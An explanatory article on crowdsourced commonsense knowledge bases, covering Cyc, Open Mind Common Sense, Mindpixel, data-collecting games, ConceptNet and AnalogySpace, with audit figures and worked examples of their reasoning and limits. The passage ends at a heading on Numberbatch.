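# What crowdsourced commonsense knowledge bases achieved and where they stalled

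## Common sense for machines and the idea of writing it down

Commonsense knowledge is what people in a community assume nearly everyone around them knows about everyday life, for example that a knife may cut you if you hold it by the blade. Computers start with none of it, so from 2000 onward several projects asked volunteers or paid workers to write it down in a knowledge base, a stored collection of statements that a program can look up or reason with. Open Mind Common Sense gathered English sentences from volunteers, and researchers then built ConceptNet, a network of linked concepts, from them. Volunteers on Wikidata did similar work for encyclopedic facts, and paid workers described the causes and effects of ordinary events for a collection called ATOMIC. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have since taken over most of the work these collections were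 built for. But a language model stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which nobody can correct the way they would correct a sentence, so the written collections still interest people who want AI systems whose beliefs they can check.

### Why programs need it

*Beating Common Sense into Interactive Applications* (Lieberman, Liu and colleagues, 2004) defines common sense as a great many simple facts about everyday life, together with the ability to use them easily at the right moment. One example is that things fall down, not up. Some of the facts hold only within a community. The bride and groom exchange rings at a Christian or Jewish wedding, while at a Hindu wedding, according to the paper, necklaces serve the same purpose.

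Much of this knowledge never appears in print. Lenat (1995) pointed out in *CYC* that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Saying such things aloud would confuse or insult the listener, so textbooks and encyclopedias leave them out, and a program cannot copy them from those sources.

The gap shows up in ordinary requests. Lieberman and colleagues observed that people new to search engines often type their problem, such as "my cat is sick", where an experienced user would type "veterinarians" and the name of a city. An engine that only matches words returns pages on which those words occur. To get from the problem to the vet, a program needs several facts that the user never mentioned. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, built a small program called Reformulator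 that makes the connection. It works directly on English sentences, matching them against patterns to produce new sentences. Its reasoning about the cat runs roughly as follows:

1. The user is a person and people care about their pets, so the user cares about their pets and wants them healthy.
2. The cat is sick and cats are pets, so the user has a sick pet.
3. Vets help sick pets, which the program rewrites as "heal" and then as "make healthy".
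4. The user wants a healthy pet, has a sick one, and a vet can change that, so the user wants to call a vet.
5. A vet is a person, and calling a person is something one can actually do, so the program searches for "call a veterinarian".

The third step has a small gap. One of the program's starting facts is that vets help sick *animals*, but none of its facts or eight rules allow it to infer that vets help sick *pets*. The rule that turns "cat" into "pet" is also unreliable. It replaces any kind of thing with the broader kind it belongs to, so it would also turn "no cat can bark" into "no animal can bark". A reader can find both faults within minutes because every step is an English sentence, which Singh counted as an advantage for maintaining and debugging the knowledge base.

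Translation raises the same problem. In one of Lenat's examples, Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has separate words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that a whistling kettle means the water is hot. The stakes are higher for robots. Davis and Marcus's 2015 review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a hypothetical robot waiter that picks up a wine glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour wine into the glass, but hardly any text mentions this case, and the robot may need the fact only once.

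### Cyc: experts writing logic

The first large attempt to supply such knowledge was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at an American research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. He saw a circular problem in which a program needs common sense to understand text but cannot learn much by itself, because learning builds on what the learner already knows. In "the box is in the pen", for example, only knowledge of boxes and pens rules out the writing instrument. Lenat planned to have people write about a million statements by hand. He expected that the program could then begin to read and learn for itself from the mid-1990s. He later wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd began the project believing they had little chance of success.

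The Cyc staff wrote in formal logic. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called this a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised in outline. Cyc's first language was more limited than full logic. It described each concept as a form with slots to fill in, and the staff kept finding sentences that did not fit. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things at once, and "Every married person married someone" needs a way to say "every" and "some". The staff therefore moved to predicate calculus, the standard logic for such statements, and added extensions for statements about other statements.

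Exceptions were another difficulty. You can usually see other people's noses, but not in total darkness. The staff filed each statement under one or more contexts, each with stated assumptions such as adequate light, and treated the statement as true by default within them. At first they also gave every statement a numerical degree of certainty. They dropped the numbers because nobody knew the real probabilities, and the figures that dozens of people invented for hundreds of thousands of rules became unmanageable. In the later design, the program weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat's team also gave up completeness, the guarantee that the program will find everything that follows from its statements, to gain speed and a richer language.

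The method could produce impressive results within its range. Lieberman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a user asks a news database for a picture of someone who is disappointed and gets a picture of the runner-up in the Boston Marathon. The match depends on knowing that a marathon is a contest, that the goal of a contest is to come first, and that people who miss their goals are disappointed.

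By 1995 Lenat reported about a million hand-written axioms and a person-century of labour. Reports from 2002 put the total at 1.5 million assertions after 15 years and the cost at tens of millions of dollars. One of them gave $60 million, which is about $40 an assertion. But Cycorp, the company Lenat set up in the mid-1990s to carry on the work, puts research spending at $100 million in the first decade alone.

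Cyc never reached the stage at which it would teach itself. In an essay quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu counts about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and concludes that the project failed in its aim of building general intelligence. Cyc did have commercial uses. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a company named Lucid that was marketing Cyc and had worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. The software was supposed to give the reasoning behind each choice of patient. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base for free as OpenCyc and withdrew it in 2017. In 2023, the year Lenat died, he and Gary Marcus argued that builders of language models should learn from Cyc.

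It is still hard to say how much common sense Cyc contains. Davis and Marcus found no systematic published evaluation of it and only a few published examples of its everyday reasoning. Several organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Liu's verdict on the grand aim seems fair, since Lenat set the aim himself and missed it. The public evidence does not settle the separate question of whether Cyc's statements are any good as a source of everyday knowledge.

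### Asking everyone

Crowdsourcing instead treats ordinary people as the experts. Singh assumed that everyone already has the knowledge that machines lack, and that the web could reach millions of people who could each supply a little. They would write in plain English, since they would not learn Cyc's logical language. Open Mind Common Sense, the volunteer project that opened in 2000, followed this plan.

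The premise is hard to dispute, but people can know things without being able to state them. Davis and Marcus noted that people cannot put into words most of what they rely on when they reason about time, space, objects and other minds. A volunteer can write that a dropped glass may break, but will not work out a general theory of solid objects or reliably follow one that an expert has worked out. Davis and Marcus expected crowds to supply many good facts without the distinctions that reliable reasoning needs. Singh, by contrast, argued that formal languages had problems of their own, and that English already has the expressive power that logicians struggle to build.

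### One statement in four forms

Much of this disagreement is about form. Anyone who reads English can write, check or object to the sentence "If you hold a knife by its blade then it may cut you." The word "may" expresses the right amount of doubt, and "you" means whoever is holding the knife. The sentence is harder for a program to use. Someone else might write that grabbing the sharp end is a good way to lose a finger, and the two sentences share almost no words. A program that works on English needs further rules to connect them, and Reformulator had a whole class of rules for paraphrase.

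A triple is a statement in three parts, two things and the relation between them:

(hold knife by blade, Causes, get cut)

Programs can store millions of triples, count them and chain them together, so that a second triple linking "get cut" to "bleed" extends the first. A knowledge base made of triples is called a knowledge graph because it can be drawn as points joined by labelled links. However, the knife triple drops the "may" and doesn't show that the person who holds the knife is the person who gets cut. Breaking it into simpler triples, such as (blade, PartOf, knife) and (knife, UsedFor, cutting), loses the main point, that the person is holding the blade. Similarly, Davis and Marcus note that one triple can link a restaurant to satisfying hunger and another can link it to making money, but neither can express that the customers get the food and the owners get the money.

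As a logical rule the sentence becomes:

For all p, k and b: Person(p) ∧ Knife(k) ∧ Blade(b) ∧ PartOf(b, k) ∧ HoldsBy(p, k, b) → MayCut(k, p)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if everything before it is true, then". HoldsBy relates a person, a knife and a part of the knife, which a single triple cannot do. The letter p appears on both sides of the arrow, so the person at risk is the person holding the knife. Given that Ann is holding a bread knife by the blade, a program can conclude that the knife may cut her and show the steps in its reasoning. Writing such rules takes expert labour. Someone has to define MayCut with more rules, decide how to handle exceptions such as thick gloves and butter knives, and choose how general the rule should be, because razors and broken glass cut people too. Davis and Marcus list choosing the level of generality among the main unsolved difficulties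 of the field.

A language model can apply a commonsense fact that is not written as a sentence anywhere. If a user types the beginning of a story in which a man grabs a knife by the blade, the model gives a high probability to words about blood or a cut hand. That prediction comes from millions of weights adjusted by training on a great deal of text. Nobody had to write the rule or choose how general to make it, and the wording of the story hardly matters. But there is no entry to look up, so an engineer who wants to correct one belief has to retrain the model or alter its weights, which may change other answers.

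### Four tests

Accuracy is the share of a knowledge base's statements that human judges accept as true or likely. It is the easiest of the four tests to run, since researchers can ask people to judge a sample, but a knowledge base can easily pass it with statements that nobody needs.

Coverage is the share of the knowledge a task needs that the knowledge base contains. Size is a poor guide to it. Lenat called the number of Cyc's assertions a red herring because one general rule can replace many specific entries. Cyc has about a thousand occupations, and under a single general rule, people in one occupation rarely have another unless one is a kind of the other. With that rule and a thousand entries such as "surgeons are doctors", Cyc doesn't need a million entries such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A collection can also grow quickly at first and still lack what the next situation calls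 for, because a few facts come up constantly and a vast number come up almost never.

A knowledge base is consistent when its statements don't contradict one another or break its own rules. Everyday statements clash easily when their background assumptions go unstated, as in the examples about noses and darkness. Cyc used contexts to limit each statement to the conditions under which it holds, but volunteers typing sentences into a web page normally leave those conditions out.

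Usefulness to a reasoning system is how much better a program performs a task with the knowledge base than without it. This depends on the task as well as on the knowledge. Lieberman and colleagues found that patchy, unreliable knowledge could still help in software that makes suggestions, such as a program that offers photographs to match the email you are writing. Users can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion, but a program that has to give one correct answer fails if that answer is wrong.

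### When written knowledge allows a check

None of the four tests establishes whether people can use a knowledge base to check what an AI system believes. For people to do so, the knowledge base must be an inspectable substrate, meaning that people can read the knowledge and correct it where it is wrong, and that the system depends on it, so its conclusions change when the knowledge changes.

Brian Cantwell Smith set out an earlier, closely related pair of conditions in his 1982 MIT dissertation, in a passage that Rapaport (2004) reproduces in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. Smith hypothesised that every intelligent machine must have components that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows, and that also play a "causal and essential role" in its behaviour. Someone who doubts this hypothesis can still use the two conditions to judge a particular system.

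Reformulator meets both conditions. Without the sentence "a cat is a kind of pet", the program can no longer get from the sick cat to the vet. An encyclopedia on a shelf beside a computer meets only the first condition, and the weights of a language model meet only the second. When asked for its reasons, a language model can write out the sentence about the knife, but that sentence may have played no part in producing the answer. A program that receives readable statements as input may also reach its answer without using them. To find out, one can change the statements and see whether the answer changes.

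Reading also gets harder as a collection grows. Davis and Marcus cite three outside researchers, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who tried in 2010 to work with the version of Cyc licensed for research. They found more than 20,000 contexts, some almost empty, nested up to 50 levels deep. A trained person could read any single statement in it, but finding the one responsible for a mistake was harder.

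## Open Mind Common Sense: sentences from volunteers

Open Mind Common Sense was a website at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where anyone could type in everyday facts in English. Push Singh, Marvin Minsky, Catherine Havasi and others began work on it in 1999 and opened it to the public in September 2000.

### What the site asked for

By 2002 the site had about 25 activities, each aimed at a particular kind of knowledge. Some used fill-in-the-blank templates, such as "A hammer is for ____" or "Somewhere you find a bed is ____". Others gave a prompt and let volunteers write freely. Singh reproduces one such prompt, a two-sentence story in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor. Volunteers replied with sentences such as "Bob wanted to feel better", "People with colds sneeze" and "The doctor wore a stethoscope around his neck". The reply about sneezing is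 a general fact, but the one about Bob's wishes makes sense only alongside the story. The stethoscope is a reasonable guess about a doctor the story doesn't describe.

Volunteers also described photographs, captioned simple animations ("The small red ball rolls past the big blue ball") and wrote stories. In one story, someone who can't see in the dark fetches a flashlight, turns it on and sees much better. Singh wanted stories because he thought a program could solve some problems without a general rule, by finding a similar episode and copying what worked.

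Template answers were clearer and easier for software to analyse, but the team kept the free-form activities because it worried that templates would gather only a small part of what people could express.

### From sentences to records

Singh's team sorted the sentences with about 90 text patterns, each made of fixed words and gaps. The pattern "You often find X in Y" matches "You often find a hairdryer in a bathroom", so a program can record the bathroom as a location for the hairdryer. Researchers later used the same approach to build ConceptNet. Plans and typical sequences of events made up 14.4% of the collection, causes and functions 11.9%, and locations about 10%. No pattern matched 33.7% of the sentences. The free-form activities had probably brought in knowledge that the researchers had not planned for, but a program that relied on the patterns could not use it.

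Collecting the knowledge in logic would have made this conversion unnecessary. In *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2002), an essay for the technology website KurzweilAI, Singh explained why the team rejected that approach. Volunteers would have been hard to teach a logical language, and he argued that any invented language that could express everything people might want to say would have to be as complex as English. He also doubted that precision was possible. People have different ideas of a vacation, so a precise symbol for "vacation" would only hide the disagreement.

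That last argument works for vague concepts, but a lot of ambiguity has nothing to do with disagreement. "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken is hungry or that dinner is ready, and the writer knew which. In a logical language the writer would have had to choose, but with English whoever uses the data has to choose later, without being able to ask the writer.

This left much work for Singh's search program, Reformulator. To decide whether "president" meant a head of state or the head of a company, it compared the surrounding words with words that a search engine returned for each meaning, such as "election" for one and "investors" for the other. Singh called the method far from perfect, and considered ambiguous sentence structure even harder. Reformulator also had to split longer sentences, such as "A tiger is a ferocious cat that lives in the jungle", into separate statements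 about ferocity, cats and jungles so that each could match a rule. Singh was encouraged by language software that could label parts of speech with over 99% accuracy and recover about 90% of the grammatical structure of newspaper sentences. But those scores measure grammatical analysis, which a program can get right without identifying the intended meaning of a word like "president".

### How fast it grew

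By August 2002 the site had collected 456,195 items from 9,296 people, or about 49 each. That was nearly a third as many as the 1.5 million assertions in Cyc, and collecting them had taken two years and, according to Singh, a tiny fraction of the cost. The comparison somewhat overstates what the volunteers achieved, because Cyc's general rules cover so much.

Singh thought both collections were far too small. In the KurzweilAI essay, he cited rough estimates of how much common sense a person has, based on factors such as how fast people form long-term memories and how many words they know. Several estimates came to hundreds of millions of pieces. Over a hundred million people were already using the web, he wrote, so one contribution from each would solve the problem.

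### The 2002 audit

In 2002 Singh and colleagues checked a sample of 3,245 items by hand. They set aside 236 that could not stand alone and 370 that were garbage. Seven judges rated the remaining 2,639 from 1 to 5 for truth, generality, neutrality (freedom from opinion) and whether they made sense. The average rating for truth was 4.28, and 75% of the items scored 4 or higher on that measure.

The 75% excludes items the team had already discarded. If it applies evenly to the 2,639 rated items, about 1,979 of them were largely true, which is 61% of the whole sample. This assumes that a rating of 4 or 5 means "true" and that none of the discarded items were usable. The second assumption may be too strict, since some of the 236 items that could not stand alone may have made sense next to the story or photograph that prompted them. If all 236 were true as often as the rated items, the figure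 would rise to 66%. Either way, a program picking a sentence at random had roughly a one in three chance of getting one that was false, doubtful or meaningless.

A statement can also be true without being common sense. The judges considered about 47% of the statements general, such as "Birds often make nests out of grass", and about 16% specific facts, such as "Eritrea is part of Africa", which a geography textbook would supply. Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, objected that nobody had a working definition of common sense to judge the entries by. One possible test is that common sense allows exceptions. The sentence about nests passes because birds also build with mud and string, but "Dew is wet" fails because dew is wet by definition. She argued that no evaluation, including her own, would be fully satisfactory without a definition of common sense.

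Vanderwende, of Microsoft Research, also challenged the idea that people leave common sense out of their writing. Writers often mention it in passing. Her software extracted "physical trauma can cause injury" from a web page saying that the ancient Egyptians knew this. The phrase "but luckily" is another clue, since someone who writes that a burn "luckily didn't leave a scar" evidently expects burns to leave scars. In a first test, Vanderwende ran the software on two dictionaries and had one judge rate 300 of the resulting sentences on the same scales.

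| Average rating out of 5 | Volunteers' sentences | Sentences from dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.28 | 4.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.42 | 4.86 |
| Makes sense | 4.55 | 4.66 |
| Generality | 3.26 | 2.40 |
| Discarded before rating | 18.7% | 26% |

(Vanderwende gives 19.6% for the volunteers' discards, which appears to add two percentages with different bases. The 606 discarded items are 18.7% of the sample.)

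The dictionary sentences did better on truth, as expected, since lexicographers had already checked them. They were less general, and included facts few people know, such as "Some brown seeds are rich in veratrine." The test used a single judge and unusual source text, so it does not establish that software matched the volunteers. It does make the need for volunteers less obvious for some kinds of facts, and Vanderwende suggested asking them for the kinds that software could not find.

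In her paper, Vanderwende also raised the problem that true facts differ in importance. She divided the number of web pages containing both "bird" and another word by the number containing "bird". The ratio was 0.139 for "fly", 0.029 for "swim" and 0.002 for "molt". Web counts are a crude measure, but a program that has to say something useful about birds needs a way to choose flying over molting, and ratings for truth do not provide one.

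### What a program could infer

The team planned a second version of the site that would draw conclusions by analogy and show them to volunteers. In one of its examples, "A mother can have a baby" leads to "A small girl can have a small dog". To see how this could work, suppose the collection also contains two sentences about holding:

1. A mother can hold her baby.
2. A small girl can hold her small dog.
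3. In these two sentences the girl takes the place of the mother, and the dog takes the place of the baby.
4. A mother can have a baby.
5. Making the same replacements in the fourth sentence gives "A small girl can have a small dog".

The conclusion is true, but the meaning of "have" has changed from giving birth to owning. If the fourth sentence had been "A mother can give birth to a baby", the same steps would have led to the false conclusion that a small girl can give birth to a small dog. Holding something does not guarantee any other relation to it, so the sentences give a reason to ask a person whether the conclusion is true but don't prove it. The team wanted volunteers to confirm or repair the program's reasoning in this way.

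The dog example also shows a limit of human-readable knowledge. Every sentence behind the bad conclusion is true, so a volunteer looking for a false entry to correct will not find one. The fault is in the rule, which only someone who understands the program can fix.

Facts about what is usually true can lead to wrong conclusions even without analogy. In an example from Singh's essay, most Canadians have brown eyes and most brown-eyed people have good eyesight. It doesn't follow that most Canadians have good eyesight, because brown-eyed Canadians are a small share of the world's brown-eyed people and could all be exceptions. One of Reformulator's rules turned "Bob drove" into "Bob owns the car", which is wrong if Bob rented the car.

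Singh accepted such mistakes as a consequence of working on a large scale. He wanted programs to combine several arguments for the same conclusion, and compared this to a table that still stands when one leg breaks. This works only if the arguments fail independently. If two arguments rely on the same misreading of "have", both will fail, and their agreement adds no support for the conclusion.

### Prototypes that made suggestions

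The first applications were ones where a mistake would do little harm. Barbara Barry, a researcher at the Media Lab, was developing a video camera that suggested shots. At a marathon, it could use the collection to suggest filming the crowd, the finish line, paramedics and people handing cups of water to the runners. The collection also included the fact that marathon runners eat pasta the day before, which could prompt a shot the person filming might otherwise have missed.

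Henry Lieberman and his students Kim Waters and Hugo Liu were building Aria, a program that looked for relevant photographs while the user wrote an email. If someone wrote "I finally got to meet Mary's sister Judy" after Mary's wedding but had no photograph labelled "Judy", Aria could offer the one labelled "Mary and her bridesmaids", because the Open Mind collection included the fact that a bridesmaid is often the bride's sister.

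Singh hoped that programs like these would also improve the collection, because a user annoyed by a strange suggestion would have a reason to correct the fact behind it. His essay describes what the prototypes were meant to do but does not report how often they helped. He said they did not need the accuracy of a medical system, which would have been impossible with only about 61% of the sampled items usable and true.

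### Checking each other's work

The plan for the second version included having volunteers rate samples of each other's knowledge. In 2005 Vanderwende wrote that she had not yet seen this feature online. She wanted to submit her software's sentences to it and learn how often contributors agreed.

Mindpixel, a rival project that the computer scientist Chris McKinstry ran from 2000 to 2005, built in checking from the start. It collected statements that were meant to be plainly true or false. Before submitting one, a participant had to judge 20 statements from other people. Each new statement was meant to get the same answer from 20 others, so checking kept pace with submissions. Participants lost status, and eventually their place in the project, if they regularly disagreed with the majority or if others could not agree on their statements.

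Mindpixel reached 1.4 million statements in January 2004, about three times as many as Open Mind Common Sense had in August 2002. If every statement went through the full check, participants made 28 million judgments. McKinstry promised participants shares in any future value of the database. The project lost its free server in September 2005, and McKinstry died the following January while preparing a new version. Psychologists later used a small selection of its statements in an experiment on how people make decisions.

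The rule was a sensible defence against jokes and nonsense, but it was less suited to statements that are only usually true, and much of common sense is like this. "People sleep at night" is useful for a program to know, but a participant who thinks of night nurses may well mark it false. Contributors who wanted to keep their status therefore had good reason to submit facts without exceptions instead, such as "Paris is in France".

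### Turning the work into a game

Typing in obvious facts is dull. Havasi, in *Open Mind Common Sense*, recalls describing the project at the time as "harnessing the power of bored people on the internet". Other researchers tried to make the work less boring. The main precedent was the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word. By July 2008 its 200,000 players had produced more than 50 million image labels, about 250 each. These numbers made games look promising, although a one-word label takes less effort than a sentence.

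Verbosity (2006), from the designers of the ESP Game, applied the idea to common sense. One player sees a secret word such as "milk" and completes sentences about it, for example that it is white or that people eat cereal with it. The other player tries to guess the word, and the first can mark each guess as "hot" or "cold". A correct guess suggests that the clues were accurate. Other safeguards included random pairing, so that friends could not cheat together. A game could also accept an answer only after several pairs had given it. If each pair is right at least half the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* pairs are all wrong is at most (1/2)ⁿ, or about 3% for five pairs.

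The designers expected such methods to keep errors out of the data, but ConceptNet, which took in Verbosity's output, still had to filter out bad answers from the game. The release notes for ConceptNet 5.8 mention these filters, along with others for some unhelpful contributors and topics in Open Mind Common Sense. Bad answers may have got through partly because a clue only has to lead the partner to the word, and "rhymes with silk" does that without giving any useful information about milk.

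The game Common Consensus collected everyday goals. Programs need these to work out what a user is trying to do, according to MIT Media Lab's *CommonConsensus*. The game was based on *Family Feud*, an American television show in which contestants score by guessing popular answers to a survey, so it used an answer's popularity to judge its quality. A test with a few players produced about 550 different answers, according to Rodosthenous and Michael in *A Hybrid Approach to Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*. The test was too small to show whether the game could have grown.

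Open Mind's researchers built a version of Twenty Questions. The program used statistics on the existing collection to choose the most informative questions, and the player's answers became new entries. Speer, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2009) found that users enjoyed the game and entered knowledge faster than through a more traditional interface.

A later game, FindItOut, collected much more data per round. Renţea (2022), in *A Survey of Crowdsourcing Methods for Commonsense Knowledge Collection*, describes it as a contest in which two players question each other to identify a hidden card. The game records the questions, the answers and the cards that players remove. If a player hears that the hidden object isn't found in kitchens and removes "oven", the game records that ovens are found in kitchens. In a trial, 125 players produced more than 150,000 entries in 2,430 rounds, about 62 a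 round. The researchers recruited the players through a crowdsourcing platform, so the trial doesn't show whether people would play the game without being recruited.

### The end of collection

Singh died in February 2006, before he could take up a planned professorship at MIT, and Havasi went on to direct the project. The English collection grew to more than a million sentences from over 35,000 contributors. Close to half of the sentences arrived in the first two years, and a million is less than 1% of the hundreds of millions that Singh thought a machine would need. The project also had sister collections in Korean, Japanese, Portuguese and Dutch. The Japanese effort, run with the company Nihon Unisys, lasted until 2016. Havasi writes that the team no longer actively collects sentences.

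## ConceptNet: a graph built from the sentences

Hugo Liu and Push Singh published the first version of ConceptNet, a knowledge graph built from the sentences of Open Mind Common Sense, in 2004. Later versions added dictionaries, encyclopedic data and material in dozens of languages, and by 2017 the graph had more than 21 million links.

### From a sentence to a weighted triple

In a sample record on its website, ConceptNet stores a volunteer's sentence, "You can use an example to explain something", as (example, UsedFor, explain). The record also keeps the original sentence, the volunteer's user name, the language and a weight of 1.

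Havasi, Speer and Alonso, in *ConceptNet 3*, describe how their software produced such triples in 2007:

1. It corrects common spelling mistakes and splits long sentences into simpler ones.
2. It matches each sentence against patterns like those Singh's team had used, so that "X is used for Y" yields the relation UsedFor.
3. It removes punctuation and very common words from the two phrases, cuts the remaining words down to their stems and puts the stems in alphabetical order. "An endangered species of plant" becomes "endang plant speci".
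4. It treats all phrases that end up with the same text as one concept, and links the two concepts with the relation.

If the software cannot determine which relation a sentence expresses, it can record a vague link showing only that the two concepts are related.

Each statement started with a score of 1, for the person who entered it. The score rose by one whenever someone else independently entered a sentence that produced the same triple. Visitors to Open Mind Commons, an updated version of the original website, could also raise or lower a score by one. Singh had planned this kind of checking by other volunteers in 2002, but most points still came from repeated entries. The top English statement was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people had entered. In Portuguese, 318 contributors had written that people sleep when they are tired.

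This kind of score partly measures how easily a fact comes to mind. A true but unusual statement from one person had a score of 1, and so did a joke that nobody had voted down. Statements with scores of zero or less were mostly nonsense, such as "A garage is for asdfghjkl". The software marked negative statements separately from the score, so "People don't want to be hurt" could have a high score. Only 1.8% of the English statements were negative.

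### What the triple leaves out

Word sense is the most obvious loss. A point in the graph is normally a word or phrase as people write it, so "lead" covers the metal, the dog's leash and the act of guiding someone. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017) defended this choice in *ConceptNet 5.5*, arguing that ambiguous terms are easy to match with ordinary text because it is ambiguous too. ConceptNet version 5.7 added labels for particular senses where a source supplied them, but according to the release notes, much of the data still consists of ambiguous words.

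The early clean-up steps also introduced confusions. Sorting the stems alphabetically made "a house dog" and "a dog house" the same concept. Havasi and colleagues accepted such collisions because they had found this level of detail suitable for reasoning about ordinary text without marked word senses. Until version 5.5, the graph reduced words to their base forms, which turned "United States" into "unite state". Version 5.5 kept the words as written and connected their forms with extra triples, such as (driving, FormOf, drive).

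Triples also omit quantity, conditions and context. ConceptNet 3 contained "People are hairdressers", which is true of a few people, in the same form as "Dogs are animals", which is true of every dog. The score doesn't show this difference, because it counts the people who support a statement rather than the share of people who cut hair. "Fire can burn you" leaves out the condition that you have to get close enough. "A cookie is a biscuit" leaves out where it applies, since it is correct in Britain and wrong in the United States.

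Havasi and colleagues tested the graph's contents by comparing them with WordNet, a network of English words that specialists compiled at Princeton University. They took statements of the form "X is a Y" in which both concepts were single words. WordNet contained both words for 5,595 of these statements, and it also had the connection for 2,530 of them, or 45%. For randomly shuffled pairs, such as "soy is a kind of peninsula", the figure was 4%.

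The team examined ten of the statements that WordNet did not support. Five were correct but absent from WordNet, including "Cats are predators". The other five were vague, unreliable or wrongly parsed, as when the software read "Babies are fun" as a statement about what kind of thing a baby is. If half of the unsupported statements were faulty, about 27% of all the compared statements were faulty. Ten cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the result is close to that of the 2002 audit, in which a quarter of the rated sentences scored below 4 out of 5 for truth.

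### Growth by merging other sources

In 2008 the graph had about 250,000 statements, all of them from volunteers' sentences. Speer and Havasi (2012), in *Representing General Relational Knowledge in ConceptNet 5*, presented a broader project, a graph of general human knowledge and of how people express it in language. By version 5.5 it combined these sources:

| Source | What it is | What it supplies |
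|---|---|---|
| Open Mind Common Sense and sister projects | Volunteers' sentences | Uses, parts, locations, causes, goals |
| Word games such as Verbosity | Players' clues | Everyday associations |
| Wiktionary | A dictionary that anyone can edit | Synonyms, translations, word forms |
| Open Multilingual WordNet | WordNet and its counterparts in other languages | Word senses, kinds and parts |
| DBpedia (a subset) | Facts extracted from Wikipedia's information boxes | Facts about named people, places and works |
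| OpenCyc | The free part of Cyc | A hierarchy of kinds of things |
| JMDict | A Japanese dictionary | Translations from Japanese |

The merged graph had over 8 million points, about 1.5 million of them English, and at least 10,000 in each of 83 languages. But 18.1 million of the roughly 21 million links came from Wiktionary, so most of the growth since 2008 came from a dictionary. Speer and colleagues said that much of ConceptNet's character still came from the volunteers and the games, because these supplied relations such as UsedFor that connect everyday things.

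Every source has to fit the graph's 36 core relations, and some information is usually lost because each source divides up word meanings differently. According to the ConceptNet notes on version 5.2, the team also removed statements they had taken from ReVerb, a program that extracts facts from web pages, because they "couldn't filter it well enough".

### AnalogySpace: filling gaps by similarity

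Volunteers write down whatever occurs to them, which leaves obvious gaps. Someone may have written that dogs have four legs, for example, while nobody has written that cats do. *AnalogySpace* (Speer, Havasi and Lieberman, 2008) describes a method that finds such gaps and suggests how to fill them. It builds on an earlier program by Tim Chklovski, which counted the features that two things share and carried further features over from one to the other.

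AnalogySpace arranges the whole graph as a table of numbers, or matrix. Each row is a concept. Each column is a feature, which is a statement with one concept missing, such as "___ has fur". A cell holds a positive number if the graph affirms the statement, a negative number if it denies it, and zero if it has no information. Here is a small invented example in which nobody has entered the cat's legs and somebody has confused rabbits with the Easter Bunny:

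| | is a pet | has fur | has a tail | has four legs | lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rabbit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition is a standard technique that rewrites any matrix A as a product of three simpler ones:

A = U Σ Vᵀ

U describes the concepts and V describes the features, both in terms of a set of underlying patterns. Σ lists how strongly each pattern appears in the data, from strongest to weakest. Truncating the decomposition means keeping only the strongest *k* patterns. Multiplying the shortened matrices gives an approximation of the original table.

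In the example the strongest pattern is roughly "furry pet", and its strength is 3.290. The cat's share in the pattern is 0.476 and the share of "has four legs" is 0.378, so with *k* = 1 the new value for the cat's legs is 0.476 × 3.290 × 0.378, or about 0.59. The whole table becomes:

| | is a pet | has fur | has a tail | has four legs | lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
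| cat | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| rabbit | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The cat's value for having legs has risen above 0.5, and the rabbit's value for laying eggs has fallen from 1 to 0.42. A program that accepted values above 0.5 would therefore get all fifteen cells right. However, the mistake about the rabbit has also given the dog and the cat small positive values for laying eggs. In a table with thousands of animals, one stray entry has much less influence, but a mistake that many volunteers share would persist and spread to other animals.

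The real system normally kept 50 or 100 patterns and left out concepts with fewer than four statements. It also scaled the rows so that "person", which volunteers had written a lot about, did not dominate the results. The strongest pattern separated things people want, such as love and vacations, from things they don't, such as slavery and losing their keys. Given "knife, fork, spoon", the program added "plate" and "chopsticks", and it could name shared features that justified the choice, such as being found in the kitchen. It could also pick out existing statements that fitted badly with the rest, including "Books taste good".

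Speer and colleagues asked 40 students and recent graduates to rate a mixture of statements. A rating of "generally true" earned 2 points, "sometimes true" 1, "don't know" or "opinion" 0, and anything worse −1. Statements that volunteers had entered averaged 1.32, and AnalogySpace's new ones averaged 1.03. An older method that analysed each relation separately scored 0.88, and random combinations scored −0.64. The new statements were nearly as credible as the volunteers' statements, although the test favoured statements to which AnalogySpace gave high scores. The test did not measure whether anyone needed the statements.

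Open Mind Commons turned these guesses into questions for its visitors, carrying out Singh's plan to have volunteers confirm a program's analogies. A person therefore checked each guess before it entered the knowledge base. A program that uses the numbers directly is harder to correct, because each value depends on many statements and deleting a false one changes the value only slightly.

### Numberbatch: mixing the graph with text

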